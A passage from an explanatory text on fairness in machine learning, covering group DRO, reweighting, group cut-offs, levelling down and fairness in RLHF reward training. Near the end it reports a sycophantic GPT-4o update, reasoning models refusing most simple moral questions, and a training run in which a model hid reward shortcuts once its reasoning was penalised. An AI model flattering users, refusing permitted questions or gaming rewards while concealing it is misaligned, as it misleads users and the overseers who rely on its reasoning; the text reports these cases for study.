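A team whose objective is worst-group error can train on it directly. The loss becomes the highest average loss of any group, and the computer looks for the model that makes this as small as possible. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced a practical way to do this, known as group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Each group g has a weight, q_g, and the weights add up to 1. At every step, the computer does the following:

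1. Multiply each q_g by e^(η × L_g), where L_g is the group's current loss and η is a step size.
2. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the sum of q_g × L_g.

In the earlier example with one adjustable number, x, the best value was 0 for group A and 1 for group B. Ordinary training settled at 0.1, with losses of 0.01 for A and 0.81 for B. If both groups start with a weight of 0.5 and η is 1, the multipliers are e^0.01, or 1.01, for A and e^0.81, or 2.25, for B. After rescaling, the weights are 0.31 for A and 0.69 for B.

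The slope of the weighted loss is 0.31 × 0.2 − 0.69 × 1.8, or −1.18. With a step size of 0.1 for the model, x rises from 0.1 to 0.218. Group B's loss falls from 0.81 to 0.61, while group A's rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The worst loss reaches its minimum when x is 0.5, where both groups have a loss of 0.25.

Earlier versions put all the weight on whichever group the model was currently doing worst on, and Sagawa and colleagues found that this could make training unstable. Shifting the weights gradually avoided the problem and took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

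The method failed at first on large neural networks. These networks can fit every training example, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves no worst group to favour. In one test, networks learned to recognise blond hair in the CelebA photographs, where blond men are rare. Both ordinary and worst-group training reached almost 100% accuracy on every group in the training data, but only 41.1% on the worst group in new images.

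Sagawa and colleagues strengthened regularisation by raising the penalty on large weights to 1,000 times its usual value, so that the network could no longer memorise all the training data. This raised worst-group accuracy on new images to 86.7% with worst-group training, but lowered it to 37.8% with ordinary training, which favoured average accuracy over accuracy on the rare group. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

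They also compared group DRO with the simpler approach of giving every group equal weight throughout. Waterbirds contains pictures of birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, and MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Ordinary training | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
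| Waterbirds | average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| | worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| | worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| | worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal weights achieved most of the improvement on the two image datasets but slightly reduced performance on the worst group in MultiNLI, where the network concentrated on the rarest group at the expense of others that were harder to fit.

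Better fixed weights might not have helped. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable weights always exist if the loss is convex, but neural networks don't have convex losses. Suppose two groups have losses of 0 and 1 under one model, 1 and 0 under another, and 0.6 each under a third. The third model has the lowest worst-group loss, but its weighted average is always 0.6, while one of the other two always has a weighted average of 0.5 or less. A weighted sum couldn't find Q for the same reason.

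Models also tend to do worse on new data from small groups than their training loss on those groups suggests. In Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

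Worst-group training can backfire if one group's outcomes are simply less predictable. That group's weight keeps growing, so the other groups lose accuracy while the less predictable group barely improves. A team should plot each group's loss during training and stop if the worst group is no longer improving.

### Reweighting the examples

Another method changes the weights once, before training. Each example gets the weight

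P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually have it. Suppose a lender has records of 800 people in group A, of whom 400 repaid, and 200 in group B, of whom 40 repaid. Overall, 44% repaid, so the weight for someone in group B who repaid is 0.2 × 0.44 / 0.04, or 2.2.

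| Group and label | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 400 | 0.88 | 352 |
| A, defaulted | 400 | 1.12 | 448 |
| B, repaid | 40 | 2.2 | 88 |
| B, defaulted | 160 | 0.7 | 112 |

In the weighted data, 44% of each group repaid, so group membership no longer predicts the label. The method is quick, leaves the training program unchanged and doesn't require knowing anyone's group once the model is in use. Amsterdam chose it for its welfare model.

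Group B's weighted count is still 200, so the weights don't make it count for more in total. They push the model towards equal selection rates, so they are a poor choice for a team that wants equal error rates. They don't guarantee equal selection rates either, because the other features may still separate the groups. Agarwal and colleagues found that reweighted models were often efficient but still had a substantial gap. The weights may also have no effect on a network that fits every training example, for the same reason that worst-group training failed without regularisation.

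### Moving the cut-offs

The last method gives each group its own cut-off and doesn't change the training. For equal selection rates, a team can set the cut-offs with the formula that Sharma and colleagues applied to their soft labels. If group A is 80% of people and group B is 20%, a λ of 0.05 gives cut-offs of 0.531 for A and 0.375 for B.

Sakata and Fukuchi describe how to find these cut-offs. A team trains a model to predict probabilities and chooses the largest gap it will accept. A computer then searches for the smallest shift in the cut-offs that meets this limit, repeatedly halving the range of possible values. If a regulator later demands a smaller gap, the team can repeat the search without retraining the model.

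Equalised odds is harder because it involves two error rates. Lowering a group's cut-off catches more people who have the outcome but also flags more who don't, so a single cut-off can't set the two rates independently. To make both rates exactly equal across groups, the team may have to replace some predictions with random ones in the groups the model serves better. Cruz and Hardt show that allowing a small difference between groups can remove the need for this. In their example, allowing a difference of 5 points let the model use an ordinary cut-off for every group.

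The method requires the team to know each person's group when it makes the decision. The team may not have that information, or the law may forbid using it. Moving a cut-off also doesn't improve the scores. If the scores barely separate good risks from bad ones in group B, a new cut-off will only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

### How the methods compare

In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues tested their reduction on data about income, reoffending, bar exams and Dutch occupations. It matched or beat reweighting, relabelling borderline examples and using a separate cut-off for each group. Separate cut-offs reliably removed the gap between groups, but sometimes caused more errors than the reduction did when it left a similar gap.

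Cruz and Hardt argued that comparisons of this kind had two common flaws. Researchers often started the rival methods from models of different quality, and they required group cut-offs to achieve exact equality while allowing other methods a small gap. To correct the first flaw, Cruz and Hardt reset each "fair" model's group cut-offs for accuracy alone, a step they call unprocessing, which showed how good the model's underlying scores were. To correct the second, they found the best cut-offs for every permitted gap from zero upwards.

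They trained about 11,000 models on five large sets of US census data and one of medical data, using equalised odds as the fairness objective. In every case, they could take the most accurate model, change its cut-offs, and match or beat all the others at every size of gap, within the margin of error. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model came from a fairness method. The method helped by producing better scores, and changing the cut-offs then narrowed the gap.

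This result has a theoretical explanation. If a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, adjusting the cut-offs works nearly as well as any method can. Good models often produce such scores on tables of census data. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where scores may be much further from the true probabilities.

Newer studies are less favourable to adjusting cut-offs alone. Sakata and Fukuchi trained a network so that people's features lay close to the decision boundary of the fairest classifier, then moved the cut-offs as usual. This gave consistently better trade-offs than moving the cut-offs of an ordinary model, and its results were comparable to those of methods that retrain for every limit. The FairGround results described earlier also show that how much accuracy is lost can depend heavily on the type of model.

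For tabular data, it is still sensible to start by adjusting the cut-offs of the most accurate model, then check whether any other method does better. Worst-group training suits problems where each group can't be given its own cut-off. In the CelebA test, one group was "blond men", and setting a separate cut-off for them would require already knowing who is blond, which is what the model has to predict.

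### Closing a gap by making people worse off

All the methods that aim for equality are open to the levelling-down objection, which philosophers have long raised against strict egalitarianism. These methods can close a gap by making the better-off group worse off instead of helping the worse-off group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that fairness methods often do this.

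Their main example is a cancer-screening model with lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. Suppose it finds 60 of 100 cancers in Black patients and 80 of 100 in white patients. The team could lower the cut-off for Black patients until the model found 80 of their cancers too, and accept more false alarms. It could also adjust the model to find 70 in each group, which would find ten more cancers in Black patients and miss ten more in white patients. Missing more cancers in white patients does not help Black patients, who could get the ten extra diagnoses without it.

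Equal recall permits either result, so which one occurs depends on the accuracy requirement. Reversing uncertain predictions loses the least accuracy, and both groups have some. Reversing a few in each group therefore loses less accuracy than reversing many in one, so levelling down is often the most accurate way to reach equality.

Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran the introductory examples of two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the measure rose for the disadvantaged group and fell for the other. The toolkits' standard reports gave only the difference between groups, so a user would not have seen the fall. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite work on image recognition in which most fairness methods reduced the average recall of every group.

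A frontier of overall error against the gap between groups also hides the problem. Suppose one model has error rates of 10% for group A and 20% for group B, and another has 20% for both. The second has more errors but a smaller gap, so neither dominates the other on those two measures, even though the second is worse for group A and no better for group B. Plotting the groups' error rates against each other, as Tanji and colleagues do, makes this visible.

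Lambrecht and Tucker found that an online careers advertisement reached more men than women. Meta later changed how it delivers advertisements for opportunities such as jobs, as part of a legal settlement. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that the change reduced the differences that the settlement measures, but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the advertisements. The settlement did not forbid meeting its targets in this way.

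Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum performance levels instead of equality. A hospital might require a recall of at least 80% for every group. Reducing recall for white patients would not help meet that target, so there would be no reason to do this unless it was necessary to help another group or avoid errors. They tested the idea on the Adult dataset by raising the minimum share of positive predictions. The rate for women rose until it equalled the rate for men, and then both rose together.

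For the same gap, a floor reduces accuracy more than an equality constraint does. A team can limit the loss by choosing a lower floor. Mittelstadt and colleagues raised the rate for women only as far as an equality constraint would have, and left the rate for men unchanged. The resulting model was more accurate than the one with equal rates, though a gap remained. They report these results on the training data, so the exact figures might not hold for new people.

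A single floor for all groups doesn't protect a group that is well above it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests combining equality with a separate baseline for each group, so that no group ends up worse off than it would be without any fairness requirement. This completely rules out levelling down, but it may leave no acceptable model if the team can't build one that serves group B as well as group A is served now.

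The objection is weaker when the benefit is scarce. If a programme has 500 places, giving one to somebody in group B means denying it to somebody else, so a loss in group A allows a gain in group B. Recall in cancer screening is different, because finding one patient's tumour doesn't prevent the model from finding another's. But if there are too few scanners to follow up every alarm, screening becomes scarce too, which is why Mittelstadt and colleagues say that hospitals should fund the extra checks.

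They also accept that levelling down can serve a larger purpose. Officials in Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state decided whether same-sex couples could marry. The city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools to avoid desegregating them. Both measures treated everyone alike, but only the first was a step towards giving the excluded group what it wanted. A developer who lowers a model's accuracy to satisfy a formula can rarely cite such a purpose.

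### Who should set the weight

Most teams use whatever weight their engineers happen to choose, which may be zero. Some researchers automate the choice. Ekanayake and colleagues start with three weights and adjust each one during training according to its objective's share of the total loss, so that no objective dominates. This saves work, but someone still has to judge how much each objective should count, because the losses are in different units and a large loss doesn't mean great harm to people.

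*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) describes a system in which stakeholders assign weights to accuracy and to eight fairness measures, then negotiate a compromise. The measures come from three either-or questions. Should the model be fair to similar individuals, or to groups on average? Should it accept differences between groups that appear to reflect merit, or treat them as a product of injustice? Should it consider everyone, or only people who qualify? Each measure is a ratio between groups, with 1 meaning parity, so that people without technical training can compare them.

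This makes disagreements explicit, but combining people's weights is difficult. Suppose a lender and a borrowers' association must choose between model 1 and model 2, and agree to average their values of λ. The lender proposes 0 and the association 0.1, so the average is 0.05, which selects model 1. The association could have got model 2 by proposing 0.2, and the lender couldn't have offset this because λ can't go below zero. Overlap among the eight measures causes a similar problem, since a concern that appears in several of them can count several times.

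Stakeholders can also find it hard to say what λ should be. It is easier for them to choose between the models on the frontier, with the results described in numbers of people, such as model 2's 45 extra mistakes in group A and 25 fewer in group B. The team can then work out which values of λ fit that choice and use them to check whether later decisions are consistent. The stakeholders should include some of the people the model will assess, because the organisation that deploys it usually suffers little of the harm from a wrongful refusal.

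A weight that everyone accepts can still turn out to be wrong for all of them, because decisions change the people whom the model later assesses. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines when a fairer policy would have left both sides at least as well off after deployment, and one of them better off. Its main example is lending, where repaying a loan improves a person's credit score and defaulting damages it.

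Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default costs it 4, so the lender breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. Suppose also that repaying raises this chance to 85% for the next loan and defaulting lowers it to 70%. If the lender rejects a break-even applicant, the chance stays at 80%. If it accepts, its expected profit on the first loan is zero, but there is an 80% chance that the applicant repays and returns for a second loan with an expected profit of 0.25. The lender can refuse those who return after defaulting. Lending to a break-even applicant is therefore worth an expected 0.2 in the next round, a gain the original data could not show.

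Valdrighi and colleagues prove that when accepting disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point brings later gains in this way, every fairness weight below a certain level leaves both sides worse off than they could be. This holds if fairness means improving the position of the worst-off group. If it means equalising the groups, the policy may also turn away good applicants from the advantaged group, and the later gains must cover that loss. The result is another argument for objectives that help the worst-off group over objectives that equalise the groups.

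The lender's gain does not always benefit borrowers. If the lender measures its loss by errors instead of profit, its loss can fall because some people's credit has deteriorated so far that they are easy to classify. The calculations also depend on how much repayment and default change people's prospects. Valdrighi and colleagues tested a range of assumptions on US credit-score data and found that small fairness weights were often a mistake when the lender counted only the loans it made. A team would need to estimate these effects for its own applicants before using the argument to raise λ.

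### When to use a limit instead of a weight

With a weight, a large enough gain in the main objective can justify any gap. If λ is 0.067, a model with a 60-point gap scores better than a model with no gap if its error is a little more than four points lower. A constraint on the gap prevents this. A constraint is easier to defend when people have a right to a certain standard of treatment, or when falling short of it would do serious harm, as in cancer screening.

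A limit is also easier for outsiders to check. The "four-fifths rule" in the US guidelines on hiring compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. If the highest is 50%, the others should be at least 40%. An auditor can test this from the results alone, but would learn little from a promise to use a λ of 0.067 about the gap that applicants will face.

A weight makes more sense than a limit when nothing justifies a particular limit and both objectives use the same unit, such as missed diagnoses. Under a limit of 15 points, a model with a gap of 14.9 is acceptable and one with a gap of 15.1 is not, even if the first makes many more errors. The final value of the multiplier can reveal this problem, because it estimates how much the error would fall if the team relaxed the limit by one point. If the estimate is high, the team should look for a better model or more informative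 data before accepting the extra error, and tell whoever set the limit how much error it adds.

The team can also combine the two by setting a floor for every group and using a weight to choose among the models that meet it. Any limit should leave room for sampling error. A model with a measured gap of 14 points and a margin of error of 7 points may well exceed a 15-point limit once it is in use.

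## Training language models on a reward

Most requests to a language model have no recorded right answer to train on, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model to give the kind people choose. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes approval the main objective. As with a classifier, training for average approval can favour the larger group, and the reward can omit something the model must also achieve.

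### From comparisons to a reward

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which starts with a language model that developers have already trained on good example answers.

1. Collect comparisons. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and a rater picks the better one.
2. Train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is r_A − r_B. Training uses cross-entropy to bring these probabilities close to the raters' choices.
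3. Optimise the language model. It writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The third step maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's. It is zero if nothing has changed. The penalty discourages drift because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and its scores become unreliable for answers unlike those the raters saw. The number β sets how strongly drift is penalized.

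If training finds the best solution, the odds that the model gives answer A rather than B are

old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

A smaller β therefore exaggerates any difference in reward.

### How averaging treats a minority

Suppose 70% of raters always prefer answer A and 30% always prefer B. A reward model trained on everyone's choices learns to score A higher than B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the starting language model gave each answer half the time and β is 1, the trained language model gives A 70% of the time, which matches the raters. If β is 0.2, it gives A about 98.6% of the time, so people who prefer B almost never get it.

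The reward model predicts the 70% exactly. But it would learn the same 0.85 if every rater were slightly unsure and chose A seven times out of ten, and giving everyone A would then be reasonable. A team has to know who made each comparison to tell the two cases apart.

Raising β isn't a dependable way to protect the minority, because it keeps the model close to its starting point. If the starting model already gave A 90% of the time, the trained model would give A about 95% of the time even at a β of 1.

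In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated conflicting preferences with 60 artificial raters and 971 comparisons. Some raters preferred short answers, some detailed ones and some technical ones. A single reward model agreed with new raters in only 46.9% of comparisons, worse than chance. The researchers then sorted the raters into three clusters based on the answers they had chosen, and trained a reward model for each cluster. Agreement rose to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6.

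This is weak evidence that majorities dominate. The paper calls one group the majority, but each group had 20 raters, so group size alone can't explain why the single model served that group best. The test set was also small. If its raters were spread evenly, each group contributed about 80 comparisons, so the accuracy measured for each group has a margin of error of about 11 points. The researchers did not train a language model using the reward models.

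### Training for the least satisfied group

A team that knows each rater's group can try to satisfy the worst-off group, much as worst-group training does for classifiers. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a separate reward model for each group, then maximises the lowest group-average reward, minus the usual penalty for drift. Each update uses the reward model of whichever group currently has the lowest average.

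Suppose answer A is worth 1 to the majority and 0 to the minority, B is worth 0 to the majority and 1 to the minority, and a compromise C is worth 0.6 to both. If we ignore the drift penalty, an average that weights the majority 0.7 and the minority 0.3 gives A a value of 0.7 and C only 0.6, so the model learns to give A. MaxMin-RLHF trains the model to give C, because both groups then get 0.6, whereas alternating evenly between A and B would give them only 0.5 each.

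Rewards can't be compared directly between groups, because raters' choices determine only the differences between scores within each group's reward model. Adding 1 to every score in one group's model would leave its predictions unchanged but make the group look more satisfied. A team therefore has to put the scores on a common scale first, for instance by setting each group's average reward under the starting model to zero.

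Mukherjee and colleagues found that MaxMin-RLHF works less well when the least satisfied group is also rare. Each reward model is trained only on its own group's comparisons, and the bound on its error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so it is about ten times as large with 100 comparisons as with 10,000. In a test on film reviews, the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

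The proposed remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, splits the reward model into two parts. One part learns from all the raters' comparisons to score a few shared traits. The other learns how much each group cares about each trait. For example, the majority might care only about conciseness, while the minority gives conciseness a weight of 0.3 and cheerfulness 0.7. An answer that scores 0.8 for conciseness and 0.2 for cheerfulness is then worth 0.8 to the majority and 0.38 to the minority. Learning to recognise conciseness may take thousands of comparisons, but all the raters can supply them.

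The researchers tested both methods on film reviews and on school mathematics problems, using formulas to simulate each group's preferences. In the mathematics test, the majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations, but both groups valued correctness. The table shows the minority's average score. The last row comes from training on the true preferences, which a real team would not know.

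| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True preferences known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, separate reward models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data. In both tests, the researchers gave the groups a trait in common, which real groups might not have. A team can train both kinds of reward model and check which better predicts new choices by minority raters.

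Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) write in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* that optimisation may also favour common preferences. GRPO, a popular method, has the model write a batch of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the batch's average. Wang and colleagues instead compare each answer's reward with earlier rewards for users with similar preferences.

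Suppose past answers for users who like technical detail have an average reward of 0.3, and a new batch scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. GRPO discourages the first answer, leaves the second alone and reinforces the third. The personalised version reinforces all three, because each scores above these users' past average. In a film recommendation test with four options, the personalised version raised accuracy from 63.8% to 65.8%. These figures are averages over all users, so they don't show whether those with unusual tastes benefited.

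### Fairness terms in the reward model

A team can also put a fairness constraint on the reward model itself. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, calculate for each group the average probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred. They then limit the differences between groups, using self-adjusting multipliers like those of Agarwal and colleagues. The simplest version requires the reward model to agree with human choices equally strongly in every group. They call this demographic parity, although it does not equalise selection rates.

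To save computation, the method compares each group with one reference group, so ten groups need 9 comparisons instead of 45. Here too, two groups can differ from each other by up to twice the limit.

The researchers trained reward models on PRISM, a set of comparisons grouped by sociodemographic characteristics, and tested them on BBQ. BBQ includes questions about people that can't be answered from the accompanying text, so the correct response is that the answer is unknown. With the simplest constraint, Gemma-2's bias score on these questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. The score fell from 11.9 to 9.2 for Phi-3-Mini and from 11.4 to 9.1 for Qwen-2.5.

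These scores come from using the reward model to choose among the possible answers, so they don't measure how a language model would behave after training on that reward. The comparison is also with the original language models, so part of the improvement might have come from training on PRISM rather than from the constraint.

Choi and colleagues do prove a limit on how much unfairness optimisation can add:

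final gap ≤ starting gap + √(2 × KL).

If KL is 0.02, the gap can grow by at most 0.2. If KL is 0.5, the limit is 1, the largest gap possible, so the guarantee no longer restricts the gap. A high β keeps KL small, but it also preserves the starting model's biases. With a low β, the model can change more in response to a fairer reward. For Gemma-2, the researchers found good trade-offs at a β of 0.03 to 0.1.

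### Balancing several rewards

Many teams train separate reward models for different objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, show what can happen if training uses only one of them. They trained the language model Mistral-7B in several ways and scored its answers for both qualities:

| Trained for | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Share of answers that were harmless |
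|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Both, using a common direction | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| Both, after rescaling the gradients | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |

Training a model for only helpfulness or only harmlessness made it far worse on the other objective. The last two rows show that much of this damage was avoidable.

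Both methods in those rows look for a change to the model that improves every objective at once. Suppose a model has two weights. The gradient for helpfulness, which is the direction in which helpfulness rises fastest, is (3, 0), and the gradient for harmlessness is (−1, 1). Their sum is (2, 1). The dot product of this sum with each gradient shows that a small step along it raises helpfulness at a rate of 6 but lowers harmlessness at a rate of 1.

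The common-direction method takes a weighted average of the gradients, using the weights that make the result as short as possible. Here helpfulness gets a weight of 0.29, and the direction is (0.18, 0.71). Both objectives now rise at a rate of 0.53. Li and colleagues' own method first shrinks each gradient to a length of 1. The direction becomes (0.15, 0.35), and helpfulness rises about twice as fast as harmlessness. This lets an objective with more room for improvement rise faster.

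Training stops when no direction improves both objectives. The resulting balance may be one that few people would choose, so Li and colleagues also offer a version in which users set the weights. To save memory, they calculate the gradients from only the last layer of the network, so a step is not strictly guaranteed to improve both objectives.

Adding a reward can also weaken the effect of an existing one. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and the update's other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

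The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests and in a small user trial. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. This case involved a neglected objective but no gap between groups, like Suresh and Guttag's classifier with too many false alarms.

### Side effects of training for reasoning

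Developers also train models to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and usually judge success by accuracy in mathematics or programming. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested what else changes by comparing reasoning models with ordinary models of similar size, mostly from the same families. The reasoning models were trained by imitating worked solutions, by reinforcement learning with rewards for good reasoning, or by distillation from a stronger reasoning model.

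Reasoning models were better at mathematics. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 70.8%. The next table shows some other results, averaged over the models in each category. In the stereotyping tests, models had to agree or disagree with statements about social groups, first under neutral instructions and then under instructions to ignore content policies and be rude.

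| Type of model | Toxicity score | Stereotyping, neutral instructions | Stereotyping, told to ignore policies | Refused simple moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.7 | 4.9% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Imitation | 41.9 | 4.5% | 6.9% | 82.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 31.4 | 14.4% | 11.2% | 15.8% |
| Distillation | 20.3 | 10.5% | 8.8% | 32.0% |

Stereotyping rose most under reinforcement learning, but the 14.4% average under neutral instructions comes almost entirely from one small model, DeepScaleR. It gave stereotyped answers 43.0% of the time, while the other two models in that category did so 0.0% and 0.2% of the time. DeepScaleR's developers made it by applying reinforcement learning to a distilled model. That distilled model already had a rate of 39.0%, compared with 16.0% for the ordinary model, so most of the increase came before reinforcement learning.

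The results were more consistent when the instructions told models to ignore policies. In all 11 comparisons, the reasoning model stereotyped more than its ordinary counterpart, although some differences were a point or less. This is evidence that training for reasoning can reduce a model's resistance to bad instructions, but it is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is especially harmful.

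The paper's main chart makes the damage look more uniform than it was. The safety result comes from distilled models, the stereotyping result from models trained by reinforcement learning, and the other four results from models trained by imitation. No single type of model had all the losses shown. The severe decline in privacy, for example, comes from the models trained by imitation. Even after seeing examples of refusals, they revealed personal details in 82.7% of cases, compared with 22.4% for ordinary models and 5.1% for distilled models.

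Some of the losses also come from refusals. The chart shows accuracy on moral questions falling from 59.1% to 25.7%, but the models trained by imitation refused to answer 82.7% of these questions. A model that refuses to judge whether an action is wrong has become less useful, but its values haven't necessarily become worse. A team should report wrong answers and refusals separately.

Kini and colleagues suggest the models changed because training moved them too far from where they started. In tests on models with 1.5 billion weights, the KL divergence from the ordinary model ranged from about 8 to 474, and models with the largest values tended to perform worst. At such values, Choi and colleagues' limit on unfairness offers no protection. But KL divergence adds up over every word, so long written reasoning produces a large total even if each word is only slightly less predictable. Kini and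 colleagues treat a large value as a warning sign rather than proof of a cause.

### Reasoning at the time of use

A reasoning model has different weights from an ordinary model, and it also writes out its reasoning before it answers. Kini and colleagues compared the two kinds of model, so their results combine the effects of both differences. Other studies isolate the effect of writing out the reasoning by turning it on and off in the same model.

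In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to write programs for choosing job candidates, college applicants or patients. They counted a program as biased if it gave people different scores because of a characteristic such as sex, race or income. On average, reasoning reduced the share of biased programs from 64% to 40%.

The average code quality score also fell, from 0.72 to 0.59, and the two changes may be connected. Reasoning cut CodeLlama's share of biased programs from 78% to 21%, but its quality score fell from 0.47 to 0.14. The bias test checks for explicit scoring rules, so a broken or unfinished program can pass as unbiased. It also counts a rule that favours a disadvantaged group as bias.

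The benefit was smaller and less consistent in models with built-in reasoning. The share of biased programs rose from 60% to 64% for Qwen3-8B and barely changed for a distilled Llama model. It fell from 71% to 59% for Qwen3-14B, whose code also improved. For Qwen3-32B, the largest model, it fell from 56% to 7%, but the model's quality score dropped from 0.83 to 0.47.

The models' written reasoning also did not always match the code that followed. Biased reasoning often led to biased code, but in one case a model warned itself not to disadvantage any group and then wrote a program that gave extra points to men and to applicants from minorities.

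Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, found mixed effects when models made the decisions themselves. They gave descriptions of people from datasets on income, reoffending and credit to three models, each with 32 billion weights. Each person appeared twice, with only their sex or race changed. A "flip" is a pair for which the model gives different answers.

Reasoning removed 620 flips but created 3,508 new ones. The share of all 41,404 pairs with a flip rose from 1.7% to 8.6%, and it rose for every combination of model and dataset. The models were also much more confident in these conflicting answers. In the pairs where reasoning created a flip, the average difference in the probability of a "yes" rose from 2 percentage points to 84.

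By contrast, the gap in positive predictions between groups grew in four of the nine combinations, shrank in four and hardly changed in one. Both results can be true because flips in opposite directions cancel out. If changing a person's sex helps five men and five women out of 100 people, the groups' rates stay equal, but ten people get a different decision because of their sex.

The researchers removed random variation by always using the model's most likely next word. Even so, a small change in wording can change a long chain of reasoning. A team repeating the test should also change an irrelevant detail, such as the order of two facts, and count how often the decision changes. Only decision changes beyond that number are good evidence of bias.

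To separate the effects of training and reasoning, a team can test the model before and after training, with and without reasoning each time. Here is an example with invented rates of stereotyped answers:

| | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 4% |
| After training | 12% | 9% |

Training raised the rate by 7 points for direct answers and 5 points for answers with reasoning. Reasoning lowered the rate by 1 point before training and 3 points afterwards. A team that compared only the original model's direct answers with the new model's answers with reasoning would see a rise from 5% to 9%. It might conclude that reasoning was harmful and turn it off, which would raise the rate to 12%.

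### Rewarding fair answers

If training for reasoning has made a model more biased, a team can add examples that reward unbiased answers. In *FairReason*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained text models and models that also process images on different mixtures of reasoning and debiasing examples. The best balance came from reinforcement learning with about one debiasing example for every four reasoning examples. This combination reduced stereotype scores by 10% and kept 88% of the original reasoning accuracy. More debiasing examples reduced bias only slightly further but damaged reasoning much more.

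When the researchers trained models only to reduce bias, reinforcement learning worked better than imitation or distillation. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the score on BBQ's unanswerable questions from 0.79 to 0.87. This suggests that the content of the reward matters more than whether a team uses reinforcement learning. However, the training examples came from the same two bias benchmarks used for testing, so the models may have learned to handle a familiar type of question rather than to avoid stereotypes in general.

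Penalising a model whenever its written reasoning refers to someone's race or sex may teach it to use that information without mentioning it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly. Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

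Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A model trained not to mention race could similarly still use it in decisions, and the team would lose one way of detecting that. It is safer to reward fair decisions and test them by changing a person's characteristics, as Pan, Daly and colleagues did, because that test doesn't depend on the model's stated reasons.

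## Testing the system in use

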